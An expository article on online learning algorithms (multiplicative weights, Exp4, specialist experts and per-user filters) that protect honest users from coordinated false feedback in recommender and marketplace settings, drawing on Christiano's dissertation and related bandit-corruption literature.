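# Contextual bandits and collaborative filtering when some users report false losses

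## Learning from many users, and how false reports mislead it

Online learning is the part of machine learning in which a program makes decisions in sequence and gets feedback on each one before making the next. Online shops, search engines and travel sites do something similar, learning from the feedback of many users at once. Contextual bandits and collaborative filtering are two standard mathematical models of this task. In a contextual bandit, the program picks one of several actions and gets feedback only on that action. In collaborative filtering, it considers one pair of a user and a resource (such as a film, a hotel or a seller) after another, and decides whether the user should interact with the resource.

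Most of the theory assumes the feedback is accurate. Christiano's Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), drops that assumption. Some users report what they experienced, while others may report anything, alone or together, and the program cannot tell which users are which. The dissertation's main example is an online marketplace where a user searches for a product, the program recommends a merchant who sells it, and the user then reports how the purchase went. A merchant who pays people for good reviews can end up being recommended, harming honest customers.

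### Rounds, experts and regret

In each round, one user needs a decision, the program (the "learner") takes an action, and the user incurs a loss, a number that measures how bad the result was. Losses lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise. For example, a late parcel might count as 0.4 and a parcel that never arrives as 1. T is the number of rounds, N is the number of users, and n is the number of decisions each user needs, so T = nN when all users take part equally.

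The learner has M experts. An expert here is a fixed rule that in each round recommends either an action or a probability for each action. Examples are "always choose merchant A" and "choose the cheapest seller with at least a hundred sales". Nobody knows beforehand which rules are good.

The losses may follow no pattern, so no learner can guarantee a low total loss. If every merchant is bad, for example, every choice leads to a high loss. Theorists therefore measure a learner by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert, chosen in hindsight. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, points out that this compares the learner only with a restricted set of rules, so a learner can have zero regret and still perform badly if all those rules are bad. The goal is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds,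 T, so that regret per round shrinks towards zero.

### Multiplicative weights

Suppose for now that after each round the learner sees what every expert would have lost, including the experts it ignored. Following the majority is unreliable because most of the experts may be wrong every day, as in the stock-prediction example in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012). The multiplicative weights method keeps a weight for each expert and works as follows.

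1. Every expert starts with weight 1.
2. In each round the learner draws an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its advice.
3. The learner then multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − η × (that expert's loss), where η is a step size of at most 1/2.

With η = 0.1, the weight of an expert that loses 1 in every round falls below a hundredth of its initial value after 44 rounds. The random draw also matters, because a learner that always followed the weighted majority could make about twice as many mistakes as the best expert. Arora and colleagues note that no deterministic rule avoids this factor of two.

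The proof is short. Write L for the learner's expected total loss and L* for that of the best expert. The sum of all the weights starts at M, and in each round it falls at least as fast as the learner's expected loss dictates, so after T rounds it is at most M·e^(−ηL). But the sum cannot be smaller than the best expert's own weight, which is at least (1 − η)^L*. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives

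L ≤ L* + ηL* + (ln M)/η.

Since L* is at most T, regret is at most ηT + (ln M)/η. The first term grows with η because a large η makes the learner overreact to noise, and the second grows as η shrinks because the learner keeps following bad experts for too long. Setting η = √(ln M / T) balances the two terms and gives regret of at most 2√(T ln M). *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) describes the order √(T log M) as optimal when an adversary picks the losses. The bound holds however the losses are generated, even if an opponent who knows the current weights sets them.

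With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 429, or 0.043 per round. With a million rounds, it is about 4,292, or 0.0043 per round. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts, M, because M is inside a logarithm. Going from 100 experts to 10,000 raises the bound by only 41%.

### When the learner sees only one loss

A marketplace that sends a customer to merchant A doesn't learn how merchant B would have done. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machine, where a gambler learns only about the lever he pulls. In a contextual bandit there are K actions, and each expert uses the available information, called the "context" (the query, the user's history, the time of day), to assign a probability to each action. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) notes that the name may sound a little strange here, since the mathematics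 uses only the experts' advice, not the structure of the contexts.

The learner averages the experts' probabilities, using its current weights, to get a probability q(a) for each action a. It draws one action and observes that action's loss. To update the experts, it also needs loss estimates for the other actions. It usually estimates those losses as 0 and divides the observed loss by the probability of choosing that action. For example, if an action has a true loss of 0.3 and the learner picks it with probability 0.1, the estimate is 3 when the action is picked and 0 otherwise. These estimates average to the true loss of 0.3, although none of them equals it.

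Each expert's estimated loss is the average of these figures, weighted by the expert's own probabilities, and multiplicative weights can run on the estimates as before. This algorithm is called Exp4, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces it to work by Auer and colleagues in 2002. Its regret is of order √(TK log M).

The extra factor √K comes from the noise in the loss estimates. If the learner draws action a, the weighted average of the experts' squared estimates is at most 1/q(a). Action a is drawn with probability q(a), so it contributes at most q(a) × 1/q(a) = 1 to the expected square, and K actions contribute at most K. With 100 actions, the bound is ten times what it would be if the learner saw every loss. Whether √(TK log M) can be lowered slightly is still an open question, as *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (2024) notes. More important here,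 dividing by q(a) magnifies false reports as well as honest ones. A false loss of 1 on an action with probability 0.05 becomes an estimate of 20.

### Deciding about many resources

A shopper who comes across an unfamiliar seller often needs to know only whether to buy from that seller, not which seller is best. Christiano models collaborative filtering as a series of such go/no-go decisions. In each round a user meets a resource, and the learner decides whether they should interact. If they do, the user incurs a loss between −1 and 1, where a negative loss is a benefit. If they don't, the loss is 0 and the learner gets no information. The benchmark is the loss users would have incurred by interacting with every resource in the best fixed set and no others.

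Treating every possible set of resources as an expert would be computationally infeasible, because the running time of Exp4 grows in proportion to the number of experts, and 200 merchants give 2^200 sets, about 1.6 × 10^60. The regret bound would still be useful, because it depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only about 139.

This problem is also where other people's data matter most. A user could in principle try every merchant and remember the good ones, but in a large market most encounters are with sellers the user has never dealt with, and the only evidence about them is what earlier customers reported.

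### What pooling gains

Suppose the same one of M experts is best for all N users, and each user plays n rounds. If each user learns alone, each has regret of order √(n log M). If they combine their data and run one learner on all T = nN rounds, the group's total regret is of order √(nN log M), or √(n log M / N) per user. Christiano (2016), in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, treats this as the best that any collaborative method could achieve.

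With 1,000 users, 100 decisions each, 100 experts and all losses visible, the bound for a user learning alone is about 43, which is close to no guarantee over 100 decisions. With pooled data, the bound is about 1,357 for all users together, or 1.4 per user. Pooling therefore lowers the per-user bound by a factor of √1,000, or roughly 32. The difference is even greater when one expert is nearly faultless. Each user learning alone makes on the order of log M bad decisions before settling on that expert, whereas users who pool their data make about log M in total, so most of them would make none.

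All this requires knowing whose data to combine. The main comparison later is with a "pooled learner", an ordinary algorithm that is given a list of the honest users in advance and runs on their data. A real service has no such list, and the naive substitute is to combine everyone's reports.

### Fifty liars and two merchants

Suppose there are two merchants and 1,000 users who all buy equally often. Merchant A is better, with a true average loss of 0.30, compared with 0.35 for merchant B. Fifty of the users work for merchant B and always report a loss of 1 for A and 0 for B. The other 950 report truthfully.

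| | Merchant A | Merchant B |
|---|---|---|
| True average loss | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Honest users' part of the pooled average (95%) | 0.285 | 0.3325 |
| Liars' part (5%) | 0.05 | 0 |
| Pooled average | 0.335 | 0.3325 |

Merchant B now looks better by 0.0025, so a learner that relies on the pooled figures will eventually recommend it. From then on, each honest user loses an extra 0.05 per decision. Over 100 decisions, the extra loss is 5 per honest user and 4,750 for all of them, and over 1,000 decisions it is ten times as much. More data does not help, because the liars keep reporting too. The same error occurs under bandit feedback, because the inverse-probability estimates average out to the same false figures.

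Because the margin is so thin, the learner is slow to settle on the wrong merchant. If it uses multiplicative weights with η = 0.01 and sees both losses each time, the odds reach roughly 12 to 1 in favour of the wrong merchant after 100 decisions per user. If all 1,000 users had told the truth, the odds would have been about 150 to 1 in favour of the right one after ten decisions each. But the odds keep moving toward the wrong merchant, so honest users would eventually do better learning alone. A user who did so would have regret of at most 2√(n ln 2), which is less than 0.05n beyond about 1,100 decisions.

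This is consistent with the regret theorem. Over 100,000 rounds, the reported losses total 33,250 for merchant B and 33,500 for merchant A, so the learner that picks B satisfies the theorem's bound. But the theorem applies to reported losses, and 5% of the reports are false. A bound on the total reported loss of all users is therefore of little use to the honest ones, and a useful guarantee has to cover only the honest users' losses.

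Reversing the ranking in the example takes at least 48 of the 50 liars. In general, liars can reverse a true gap of Δ between two merchants once their share of the reports exceeds Δ/(1 + Δ), which is just under 1% for a gap of 0.01. This fits Christiano's remark in the 2016 paper that naive pooling is open to manipulation even by a vanishing share of users. A small share of liars can do only a small harm per decision here, since they can't reverse a large gap, but they can repeat that harm without limit. Each time all 1,000 users make a purchase, the 50 liars add 47.5 to the honest users' total loss, almost one unit per liar.

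In practice, services try to detect users who file false reports. Christiano mentions cues such as the wording of a review or the age of an account, but objects that manipulators can build convincing identities, leading to an arms race that the designers have no particular reason to win. Wording, at least, has become a poor cue. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones. People were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, and language models did no better. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy proof of purchase. This would stop much automated fraud, but not false reviews from genuine customers whom merchants pay to write them.

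The other common defence is secrecy. NBC Bay Area's *Google Search Algorithm Eyed by Regulators* reports that Marissa Mayer, then a vice president at Google, argued in the Financial Times for keeping the company's ranking algorithm secret. Christiano cites her July 2010 article as a case of "security by obscurity", in which the worry was more about manipulators than competitors. Secrecy may well slow down an elaborate attack, but the 50 liars above need to know only that bad reports hurt a merchant and good ones help. Christiano therefore assumes that attackers know the algorithm fully and coordinate perfectly, and looks for limits on the harm that hold even then.

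## What is promised: low regret for the honest users alone

The 50 liars succeeded because the learner's guarantee covered everyone's reports. Christiano changes the setup by telling the learner which user it is deciding for and by counting only honest users' losses in the guarantee.

### The model

Each round has four steps.

1. The learner sees the name of the user who needs a decision.
2. The M experts give their advice.
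3. An adversary, who may know everything that has happened so far, sets this user's loss for every action.
4. The learner picks an action and the user reports the loss. In the easier version of the problem, the learner also sees the losses of the actions it did not pick.

Let H be any group of users. Write u_t for the user in round t, a_t for the action the learner takes, ℓ_t(a_t) for its loss, and ℓ_t(x) for the average loss from following expert x in that round. Then

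OPT(H) = the minimum, over experts x, of Σ ℓ_t(x)

Regret(H) = Σ ℓ_t(a_t) − OPT(H)

where both sums run only over rounds in which u_t belongs to H. OPT(H) is the earlier benchmark, the best single expert in hindsight, applied to the group alone. The learner does not know H, and nobody reveals it afterwards.

The model also covers a liar who decides what to report after seeing the recommendation. A rule such as "report 1 if merchant A was recommended and 0 if merchant B was" assigns a loss to every action, which is all step 3 requires.

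An ordinary guarantee on everyone's reports still allows extra regret on H. Suppose a learner's regret on all reports is at most B. In each outside user's round, the learner can appear to beat H's best expert by as much as 1, because a liar can report 0 for the learner's choice and 1 for the expert's. These false gains can offset real losses on H, so the regret on H can be as large as B plus the number of outside users' rounds. With two merchants, 100,000 rounds and 5% liars, that is 527 + 5,000 = 5,527. As the number of rounds T grows, B becomes a smaller fraction of T, but the second term remains 5% of T.

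Christiano's guarantee for the version in which all losses are visible is, up to constant factors,

Regret(H) ≤ ηT + (m + ln M)/η

where m is the number of users outside H and η is the learner's step size. (The next section describes the algorithm.) If m is much larger than ln M, the best choice is η = √(m/T), and the bound is about 2√(Tm). It grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the honest users' regret per decision tends to zero even if the liars never stop.

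### Every group at once

A single run of the algorithm meets the bound for every subset H of the users, so nobody has to define honesty or say who is honest. Christiano remarks that H could also be a set of users with similar tastes.

Merchant B's 50 agents are also such a group, so the guarantee applies even to them. By their own reports, B is the best merchant. This does not conflict with the guarantee for the other 950 users, because the learner can identify each user and recommend B to the agents and A to everyone else.

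Some groups get better bounds than others, because all groups share one step size η and the term m/η grows with m, the number of users left out. For the 50 agents, m is 950, so this term is 19 times as large as for the 950 honest users. With bandit feedback, the guarantee for each group is an average over the learner's random draws, so it does not cover a group chosen afterwards because its draws were unlucky.

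### Four awkward cases

Suppose 600 users honestly report losses of 0.2 with merchant A and 0.8 with merchant B, while the other 400 honestly report the reverse. A learner that pools all the reports computes average losses of 0.44 for A and 0.56 for B, and recommends A to everyone. Each member of the minority then loses an extra 0.6 per decision, or 6,000 over 10,000 decisions. If H is the minority, Christiano's bound is about 387 per member over the same period, again ignoring constants. Over only 100 decisions, the bound is 39 and the extra loss from pooling is 60, so the advantage is much smaller. The definition therefore handles honest disagreement in the same way as lies, but the benefit is large only after many decisions.

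If a user reports truthfully for a long time and then starts lying, we can treat them as outside H from the first round. This raises m by one and the bound by 1/η, no matter when the lies come, so a long honest record does not raise the limit on total harm. With 50 outside users and 100,000 rounds, 1/η is about 45. But the bound limits only the total since the first round, so much of that harm could still arrive in one late burst.

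A user who lies about only one merchant is harder to classify. If we leave this user out of H, the bound again rises by about 45, and the user's own welfare no longer counts. If we keep the user in, the bound applies to reported losses, some of which are false. Each false report can hide at most 2 units of true regret, since it can make the learner's choice look better by 1 and the alternative look worse by 1. Three lies add at most 6, so keeping the user in gives the better bound, but 60 lies could add as much as 120, so leaving the user out would be better. Both bounds hold, and the algorithm doesn't have to choose between them.

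The last case is a group of five users with a taste that none of the other 995 share. With 100 decisions each, 2√(Tm) is nearly 20,000, but the five can't lose more than 500 in total, so this guarantee is empty. Christiano has another version, in which T counts only the rounds that belong to H and m is replaced by ln(1/p). The learner starts with a guess θ of the share of users in H, and p = θ^|H| (1 − θ)^m is the probability of selecting exactly H if each user is included independently with probability θ. With 100 experts and θ = 0.005, the bound is about 54 per member. Learning alone gives 43, so the five gain nothing from pooling. Under the simpler bound, again ignoring constants, a group must include more than about 37% of all users to beat learning alone with 100 experts.

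### What the guarantee assumes

Christiano assumes that users' identities persist. The regret that malicious users add depends on how many of them there are and not on how much data they send, which is a good defence against a few very active liars. But one person can open 1,000 accounts, each of which counts as a new outside user. Christiano concedes that enough malicious users could still do great damage, and suggests, as an open problem, charging an entry fee and redistributing it so that new liars do the honest users no net harm. This would need a way to move value between users. Known relationships between users offer another defence, which a later section covers.

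Members of H must also report their losses truthfully, but real customers are forgetful and inconsistent. Random errors that average to zero don't change the expected regret, and neither does a user who rates every merchant 0.1 too harshly, because regret is a difference between losses and the 0.1 cancels. However, if honest customers share a prejudice against a foreign seller and all mark it down even though its goods are fine, the learner will steer them away from that seller and still satisfy the bound.

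Finally, a single expert has to suit everyone in H. People who agree about books may disagree about restaurants, and if the best common rule is mediocre for most of them, low regret only means that they do about as badly as that rule. But experts can use context. A rule such as "A for books, B for meals" can be added as another expert, and the regret bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm. Members of H can also have different losses, unlike users in the models with a common reward distribution discussed later.

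Another weakness is that regret is measured on the losses that occurred. If a merchant lets quality slip once the recommendations bring in orders, the best expert also looks worse in hindsight. Regret can then stay low even though every customer would have been better off under a more cautious policy.

### Corruption budgets

Most of the literature on bandits with false feedback doesn't ask who sent it. It adds up the size of all the falsifications. If c_t is the difference between the observed and the true reward in round t, the corruption budget is C = Σ|c_t|, and regret covers every round, measured in true rewards. (This work uses rewards instead of losses, which changes only the signs.)

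*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its d known features, with unknown weights. The usual algorithm estimates the weights by regression and favours actions it is still uncertain about. A false reward does most damage when the learner knows little about the action, so the paper's algorithm gives less weight to observations of such actions. If C is known, its regret is Õ(d√T + dC), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. The first corruption-robust algorithm, designed for simpler bandits, multiplied regret by C, so adding a term proportional to C was a big improvement.

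Not knowing C weakens the regret guarantee. He et al. keep regret at Õ(d√T) as long as C is at most √T. Beyond that, an adversary can force linear regret on any algorithm that is near-optimal without corruption. In the two-merchant example, √T is 316 after 100,000 rounds, but the 50 liars have added at least 1,750 in corruption by then. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that a cautious overestimate of C is valid but can increase the regret bound.

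Regret also depends on what the adversary sees before it corrupts the losses. A weak adversary must choose the corruption for every action before the learner draws one. A strong adversary sees the draw first, so it can save its whole budget for rounds in which the learner tries an action it rarely tries, when inverse-probability estimates magnify a false loss most. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) showed that the achievable regret differs between the two adversaries in linear problems. It left open whether a learner could reach d√T + dC against the strong adversary when the true rewards also change adversarially.

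Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, answer yes. For K actions and a known budget, their algorithm has regret Õ(√(dT log K) + dC). Running it on a fine grid of actions gives Õ(d√T + dC) for general action sets, where the previous best bound had leading term √(d³T). The number of grid points is exponential in d, so an efficient algorithm with the same rate for general action sets is still missing.

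Other recent work changes the assumptions:

- Against a weak adversary, a learner can do without knowing C. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends a bound of Õ(d√T + d^1.5 C) from independent contexts to contexts that follow a Markov chain, where each depends on the one before.
- *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) allows any class F of candidate reward functions and at most C corrupted rounds. Regret is Õ(√(TD(C + log|F|))), where D measures the complexity of the problem.
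- For a seller who sets prices, *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves that no algorithm ignorant of C can guarantee regret of O(C) plus a term growing more slowly than log² T, with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

All these bounds become linear in T when liars account for a fixed share α of the rounds, because C can reach αT if each false report can be off by up to 1. The bound in *Taming the Monster Every Context* is then even larger, of order T√(αD).

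*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses an example to show why the dependence on C is unavoidable. One action always gives a reward of 0. The other gives x or −x, depending on a coin toss at the start, where x is a number between −1 and 1 that the learner sees in each round. For the first C rounds, the adversary changes the second action's reward so that it also appears to be 0. The learner therefore gets no information about the coin toss, and its expected regret is 1/4 per round whatever it does. Over these rounds, the total corruption is at most C and the expected regret is C/4.

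In that construction, the falsified rounds are also the ones counted. Counting only clean rounds, as Christiano does, may not be enough to remove the linear term. Moitra (2021), in *Rethinking Robustness*, describes a related model in which a random fraction of the responses is false (bots clicking on ads, for example). Moitra scores predictions only on the uncorrupted responses and still gives a lower bound on the average error.

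The example of the two merchants shows why the learner needs to know who sent each report. Suppose each purchase goes either well (loss 0) or badly (loss 1), users arrive in random order, and the learner sees only the chosen merchant's result, without the user's name. With 5% liars, 33.5% of reports on A and 33.25% of reports on B are bad. A market with no liars, in which A fails 33.5% of the time and B 33.25%, would produce the same reports. Honest users need A in the market with liars but B in the other, so no learner that sees only anonymous reports can have sublinear regret in both. Names would let the learner tell the markets apart, because in the one with liars, the same 50 people report every purchase from A as bad.

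The table compares the number of false reports with Christiano's bound for 1,000 users, 50 of them liars, when all losses are visible. It omits constant factors and the factor d that multiplies C in the linear bounds.

| Decisions per user | Rounds T | False reports αT | Bound with names, 2√(Tm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,472 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 14,142 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 44,721 |

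Names hardly change the bound at 100 decisions per user, but reduce it by a factor of eleven at 10,000. Budgets suit a different situation, where lies are rare but could come from anyone, including otherwise honest users, and they don't require accounts.

### Sellers and users who misreport for gain

Other researchers assume that liars have a motive and try to give them a reason to tell the truth. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies sellers who each want the learner to choose them as often as possible. Before each choice, every seller describes how well its product fits the customer, and it can exaggerate. The paper analyses Nash equilibria, in which no seller can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Under standard algorithms, the sellers in every equilibrium exaggerate until they all look about equally good, and regret is linear.

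Their remedy is to threaten sellers with removal. In the simplest version, the learner knows how features translate into rewards. It adds up the rewards a seller's descriptions implied and compares the total with the rewards customers got. If the claims exceed the results by more than 2√(k ln T) after k sales, the learner drops that seller for good. With T = 10,000, a seller can overclaim by about 61 over 100 sales, or 0.61 per sale, but by only 0.12 per sale over 2,500. If the learner doesn't know the reward function, a mechanism called OptGTM (Optimistic Grim Trigger Mechanism) uses cautious estimates of it. With K sellers, a seller who misreports while the others are truthful gains at most Õ(d√(KT)) extra selections. Regret is of the same order if all are truthful, and at most K² times that order in any equilibrium. The proofs assume that sellers never undersell themselves and that a constant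 gap separates the best seller from the rest.

*COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) checks each seller against a reward estimate built only from the other sellers' data, so no seller can influence its own test. It also uses no payments. With N sellers, regret is Õ(d√T) under truthful reporting and Õ(d√T + √(NT)) in every equilibrium.

Users can also manipulate a system by lying about themselves. Hu and Duan (2025), in *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts*, give the example of trial volunteers who misreport a history of side effects to avoid a treatment they distrust. In their model, each user comes once and wants the best expected result for themselves. Two standard methods, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling, can then have linear regret. Simple methods whose exploration ignores what users say about themselves keep users truthful, but have regret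 of order T^(2/3). Hu and Duan change the probabilities of Thompson sampling as little as possible while ensuring that no user gains by lying, and prove regret of O(ln T).

In all three papers the lies concern descriptions, and the learner can check sellers because it observes the true reward afterwards. A paid reviewer falsifies the outcome itself, so the learner has no true value to compare it with. An equilibrium also rules out gains only for someone who deviates alone, whereas Christiano allows liars to coordinate perfectly. Finally, a paid reviewer may not care what the system recommends. If merchant B pays for each bad review of A, the better recommendations that truthful users get give the reviewer a reason to be honest only if they are worth more to the reviewer than the fee.

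## Learning which users each expert should advise

Christiano's algorithm uses the names of users to limit how much one user's reports affect other users. It is easiest to follow when the learner sees every action's loss after each round. The next section adapts it to a learner that sees only one action's loss.

### Experts that can stay silent

An expert on books can't help someone looking for a restaurant. Researchers call an expert that gives advice only in some rounds a "specialist" or "sleeping expert", and say it is awake in those rounds. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Blum (1997) and to Freund and colleagues (1997). The learner chooses only among the awake experts, and its regret against an expert counts only the rounds when that expert was awake.

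Multiplicative weights needs one change to handle this. In each round the learner takes the weights of the awake experts, rescales them to add up to 1 and uses the results as its probabilities. Write ℓ̄ for the learner's average loss in that round. It then updates each weight by

w(x) ← w(x) × (1 − η(ℓ(x) − ℓ̄))

and enters ℓ̄ itself as the loss of every sleeping expert. The difference is then zero, so the weight of a sleeping expert stays where it was. (Christiano's 2016 paper prints this rule with a plus sign, which would reward experts for losing.)

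Sun and colleagues state that the resulting regret against each expert x is at most a constant times √(T_x(ln M + ln ln T)), where T_x is the number of rounds in which x was awake. The bound holds for all M experts at once.

### A copy of each expert for every group

A short proof using specialists shows that a learner can protect an unknown honest set H. For every expert x and every subset of the N users, the learner makes a copy of x that is awake only when the current user belongs to that subset. One of these copies is the best expert for H, awake exactly in H's rounds. The specialist guarantee against this copy therefore bounds the regret of H, and the learner doesn't need to know which copy it is.

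There are M × 2^N copies, but regret depends on the logarithm of that number, ln M + N ln 2. If T_H is the number of rounds that belong to H, the bound is about

2√(T_H(ln M + N ln 2)).

With 1,000 users, 50 of whom report false losses, 100 decisions per user, and 100 experts, this comes to about 17 per honest user, compared with 43 for a user who learns alone. But the computation is impractical because the learner would have to store about 10^303 weights.

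Blum and Mansour (2005) studied "time selection functions", which give each round a weight between 0 and 1. The learner must have low regret under every weighting in a given collection. Membership of H is one such function, with weight 1 for H's rounds and 0 for the others. Christiano describes protecting an unknown group as a special case of this problem, but it needs a separate function for every subset of users, so the generic algorithm again takes exponential time.

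There is a shortcut. The weight of the copy for expert x and subset H is a product of factors, one for each user in H, and each factor depends only on that user's own rounds. Call the factor for user u F(x, u). If all copies start with equal weights, the total weight of the copies of x that are awake for user v is proportional to

F(x, v) × the product, over all other users u, of (1 + F(x, u)).

The learner can therefore simulate all the copies exactly by storing one number for each expert-user pair. Christiano credits this kind of simulation to Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth (2012). The simulation works only if the starting weights treat users as independent, so it cannot use a belief that friends of honest users tend to be honest. Christiano wanted to use such information (covered in a later section), and so needed a method that allows other ways of learning H.

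### One filter per expert

Christiano's 2016 paper describes the idea as reversing the problem. It gives each expert a small learning algorithm that learns which users the expert should advise, instead of searching over subsets for the learner as a whole. The dissertation calls this algorithm a filter. For the current user, the filter outputs a participation level z between 0 (asleep) and 1 (fully awake).

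In the simplest version, each filter runs a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each user, with two options, "advise" and "sleep". A round goes as follows.

1. The learner sees the user's name, u.
2. For each expert x, the filter outputs z(x), its current probability of "advise" for user u.
3. The learner multiplies each expert's weight by z(x), rescales the results to add up to 1, and draws an expert with those probabilities.
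4. The user reports the losses. The learner computes its own average loss ℓ̄.
5. The learner charges each expert z(x)ℓ(x) + (1 − z(x))ℓ̄ and updates the experts' weights.
6. Each filter updates its two options for user u, with loss ℓ(x) for "advise" and ℓ̄ for "sleep".

Only the difference between the two losses in step 6 matters. An expert's filter lowers its participation for a user when the expert does worse than the learner for that user, and raises it when the expert does better.

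In the two-merchant example, each of the 50 liars always reports a loss of 1 for merchant A and 0 for merchant B. Suppose that for one of them, the rule "choose A" has weight 0.6 and participation 0.5, and "choose B" has weight 0.4 and participation 1. The learner picks each rule in proportion to its weight times its participation, which is 0.3 for "choose A" and 0.4 for "choose B". It therefore picks A with probability 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43, and its average loss is also 0.43. "Choose A" is assigned a loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.43 ≈ 0.71, and "choose B" is assigned 0. Because A's reported loss exceeds the learner's average by 0.57, the filter for "choose A" reduces that expert's participation for this user.

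After enough such reports, "choose A" has almost no influence on the liar's recommendations, and the learner recommends B to that user nearly every time. B's reported loss is 0, so the learner's average loss in those rounds is also close to 0. Both experts therefore receive about the same loss, and repeating the lie hardly changes their shared weights. The liar affects those weights noticeably only while the filters are still adjusting.

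### Proof of the basic bound

The excess loss of expert x in round t is r_t(x) = ℓ_t(x) − ℓ̄_t. The regret of H against x is the sum of −r_t(x) over H's rounds. The 2016 paper proves two lemmas that bound this regret.

The filter lemma holds for every expert x and every group H:

Σ z_t(x) r_t(x) ≤ Σ over H's rounds of r_t(x) + O(√(TN)).

The filter chooses rounds almost as well as if it had woken the expert exactly for the members of H. The proof compares the filter with a fixed choice for each user, "advise" for members of H and "sleep" for everyone else. For a user with T_u rounds, the standard regret bound for two options is εT_u + (ln 2)/ε, where ε is the filter's step size. Summing over all N users gives εT + (N ln 2)/ε, which is of order √(TN) when ε = √(N/T).

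The weight lemma says that no expert can beat the learner by much in the rounds where it takes part:

−Σ z_t(x) r_t(x) ≤ O(√(T log M)).

The proof depends on how the learner charges sleeping experts. Averaged over the experts' weights, the charges in each round equal ℓ̄. (In the example, 0.6 × 0.71 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.43.) The ordinary regret bound for multiplicative weights therefore gives

Σ ℓ̄_t ≤ Σ [z_t(x)ℓ_t(x) + (1 − z_t(x))ℓ̄_t] + O(√(T log M)).

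Subtracting Σ ℓ̄_t from both sides leaves the lemma.

Combining the two gives

Regret(H) ≤ −Σ z_t(x) r_t(x) + O(√(TN)) ≤ O(√(T log M)) + O(√(TN)),

which is of order √(T(log M + N)). Neither lemma assumes anything about the users outside H. The algorithm also never uses H, so the bound holds for every group at once. It does use T to set the step sizes, but a learner that doesn't know T can guess a value and restart with double the guess whenever the rounds run out.

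This bound is already better than learning alone when most users are honest, at about 21 per honest user in the running example. But it depends on N rather than the number of liars, so it is no lower when everyone tells the truth. Both of its terms also grow with the total number of rounds T, even if only a few of those rounds belong to H.

### Variance in an expert's weight

The second weakness is severe for small groups. The five users with a taste of their own have only 500 rounds between them, but √(T log M) is about 680 when the whole market has 100,000 rounds, so this bound would be useless for them even if the filter were given the group from the start.

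An expert can lose weight even when it does as well as the learner on average. Suppose that, for users outside H, expert x's loss is 1 lower than the learner's in half of the rounds and 1 higher in the other half. Its total excess loss is zero, so there is no reason for its filter to silence it for those users. But each pair of rounds, one of each kind, multiplies its weight by (1 + η)(1 − η) = 1 − η². With η = 0.1, the weight falls to 37% of its initial value after 200 such rounds, and the members of H, who need this expert, get less of its advice.

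Christiano corrects for this by adding η × r² to the filter's loss for "advise". The filter then accounts for the variance as well as the average, and stops the expert from advising users for whom it only adds noise. In effect, the filter's goal is to increase the logarithm of the expert's weight. The correction replaces √(T log M) with √(T_H log M), which is 48 for the group of five.

The best step size now depends on T_H, which the learner doesn't know. The 2016 algorithm runs each expert in parallel with step sizes suited to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to T rounds, which makes 17 versions for 100,000 rounds. This adds a regret term of order √(T log log T). Christiano treats the term as negligible, but for five users it is about 490 without constants, nearly as much as the 500 they could lose in total. The dissertation's version is more useful for them because it fixes η in advance and has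 no such term.

The dissertation also replaces the squared correction with a fixed penalty of 8η on each filter per round of full participation. Losses there lie between −1 and 1, so r² is at most 4. Half of the penalty covers the variance in the expert's weight, and the other half covers a similar error in the filter itself. The learner announces the penalty before the filter chooses z. Since the filter can allow for it, the penalty doesn't count as an error in the bounds below.

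### Weak and strong filters

Separating the filter from the rest of the algorithm lets Christiano state exactly what it must do. Let g_t be the filter's loss in round t for full participation (the expert's excess loss plus the fee), and μ_t a forecast of g_t. A filter is weakly competitive with cost R(H) if, for every group H,

Σ z_t g_t ≤ Σ over H's rounds of g_t + η Σ (g_t − μ_t)² + R(H)/η.

It is strongly competitive if z_t multiplies each squared error in the middle term, so that rounds count only in proportion to the expert's participation. Any such filter gives the learner a regret bound of order

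ηT* + (ln M + R(H))/η,

where T* is T for a weak filter and T_H for a strong one. The cost R(H) is what the honest users pay because nobody told the learner who they were.

Christiano gives two filters that treat users separately. The prior filter is the two-option learner from the basic algorithm, except that it starts with probability θ on "advise" instead of 1/2. It is strongly competitive, and its R(H) is the ln(1/p) term in the earlier bound, where p is the prior probability of selecting exactly H. R(H) is lowest when θ equals the share of users in H. With 50 users outside H, it is about 199 for θ = 0.95 and 693 for θ = 1/2. The 2016 paper removes the need to guess θ by running many values in parallel and learning which works best.

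The weak filter starts every user at full participation. If G is the sum of the expert's filter losses with a user so far, plus the current forecast, the filter chooses the z between 0 and 1 that minimises zG + (1 − z)²/η. The solution is z = 1 − ηG/2, cut off at 0 and 1. The filter's total penalty is m, with one unit for each user outside H and zero for each member of H.

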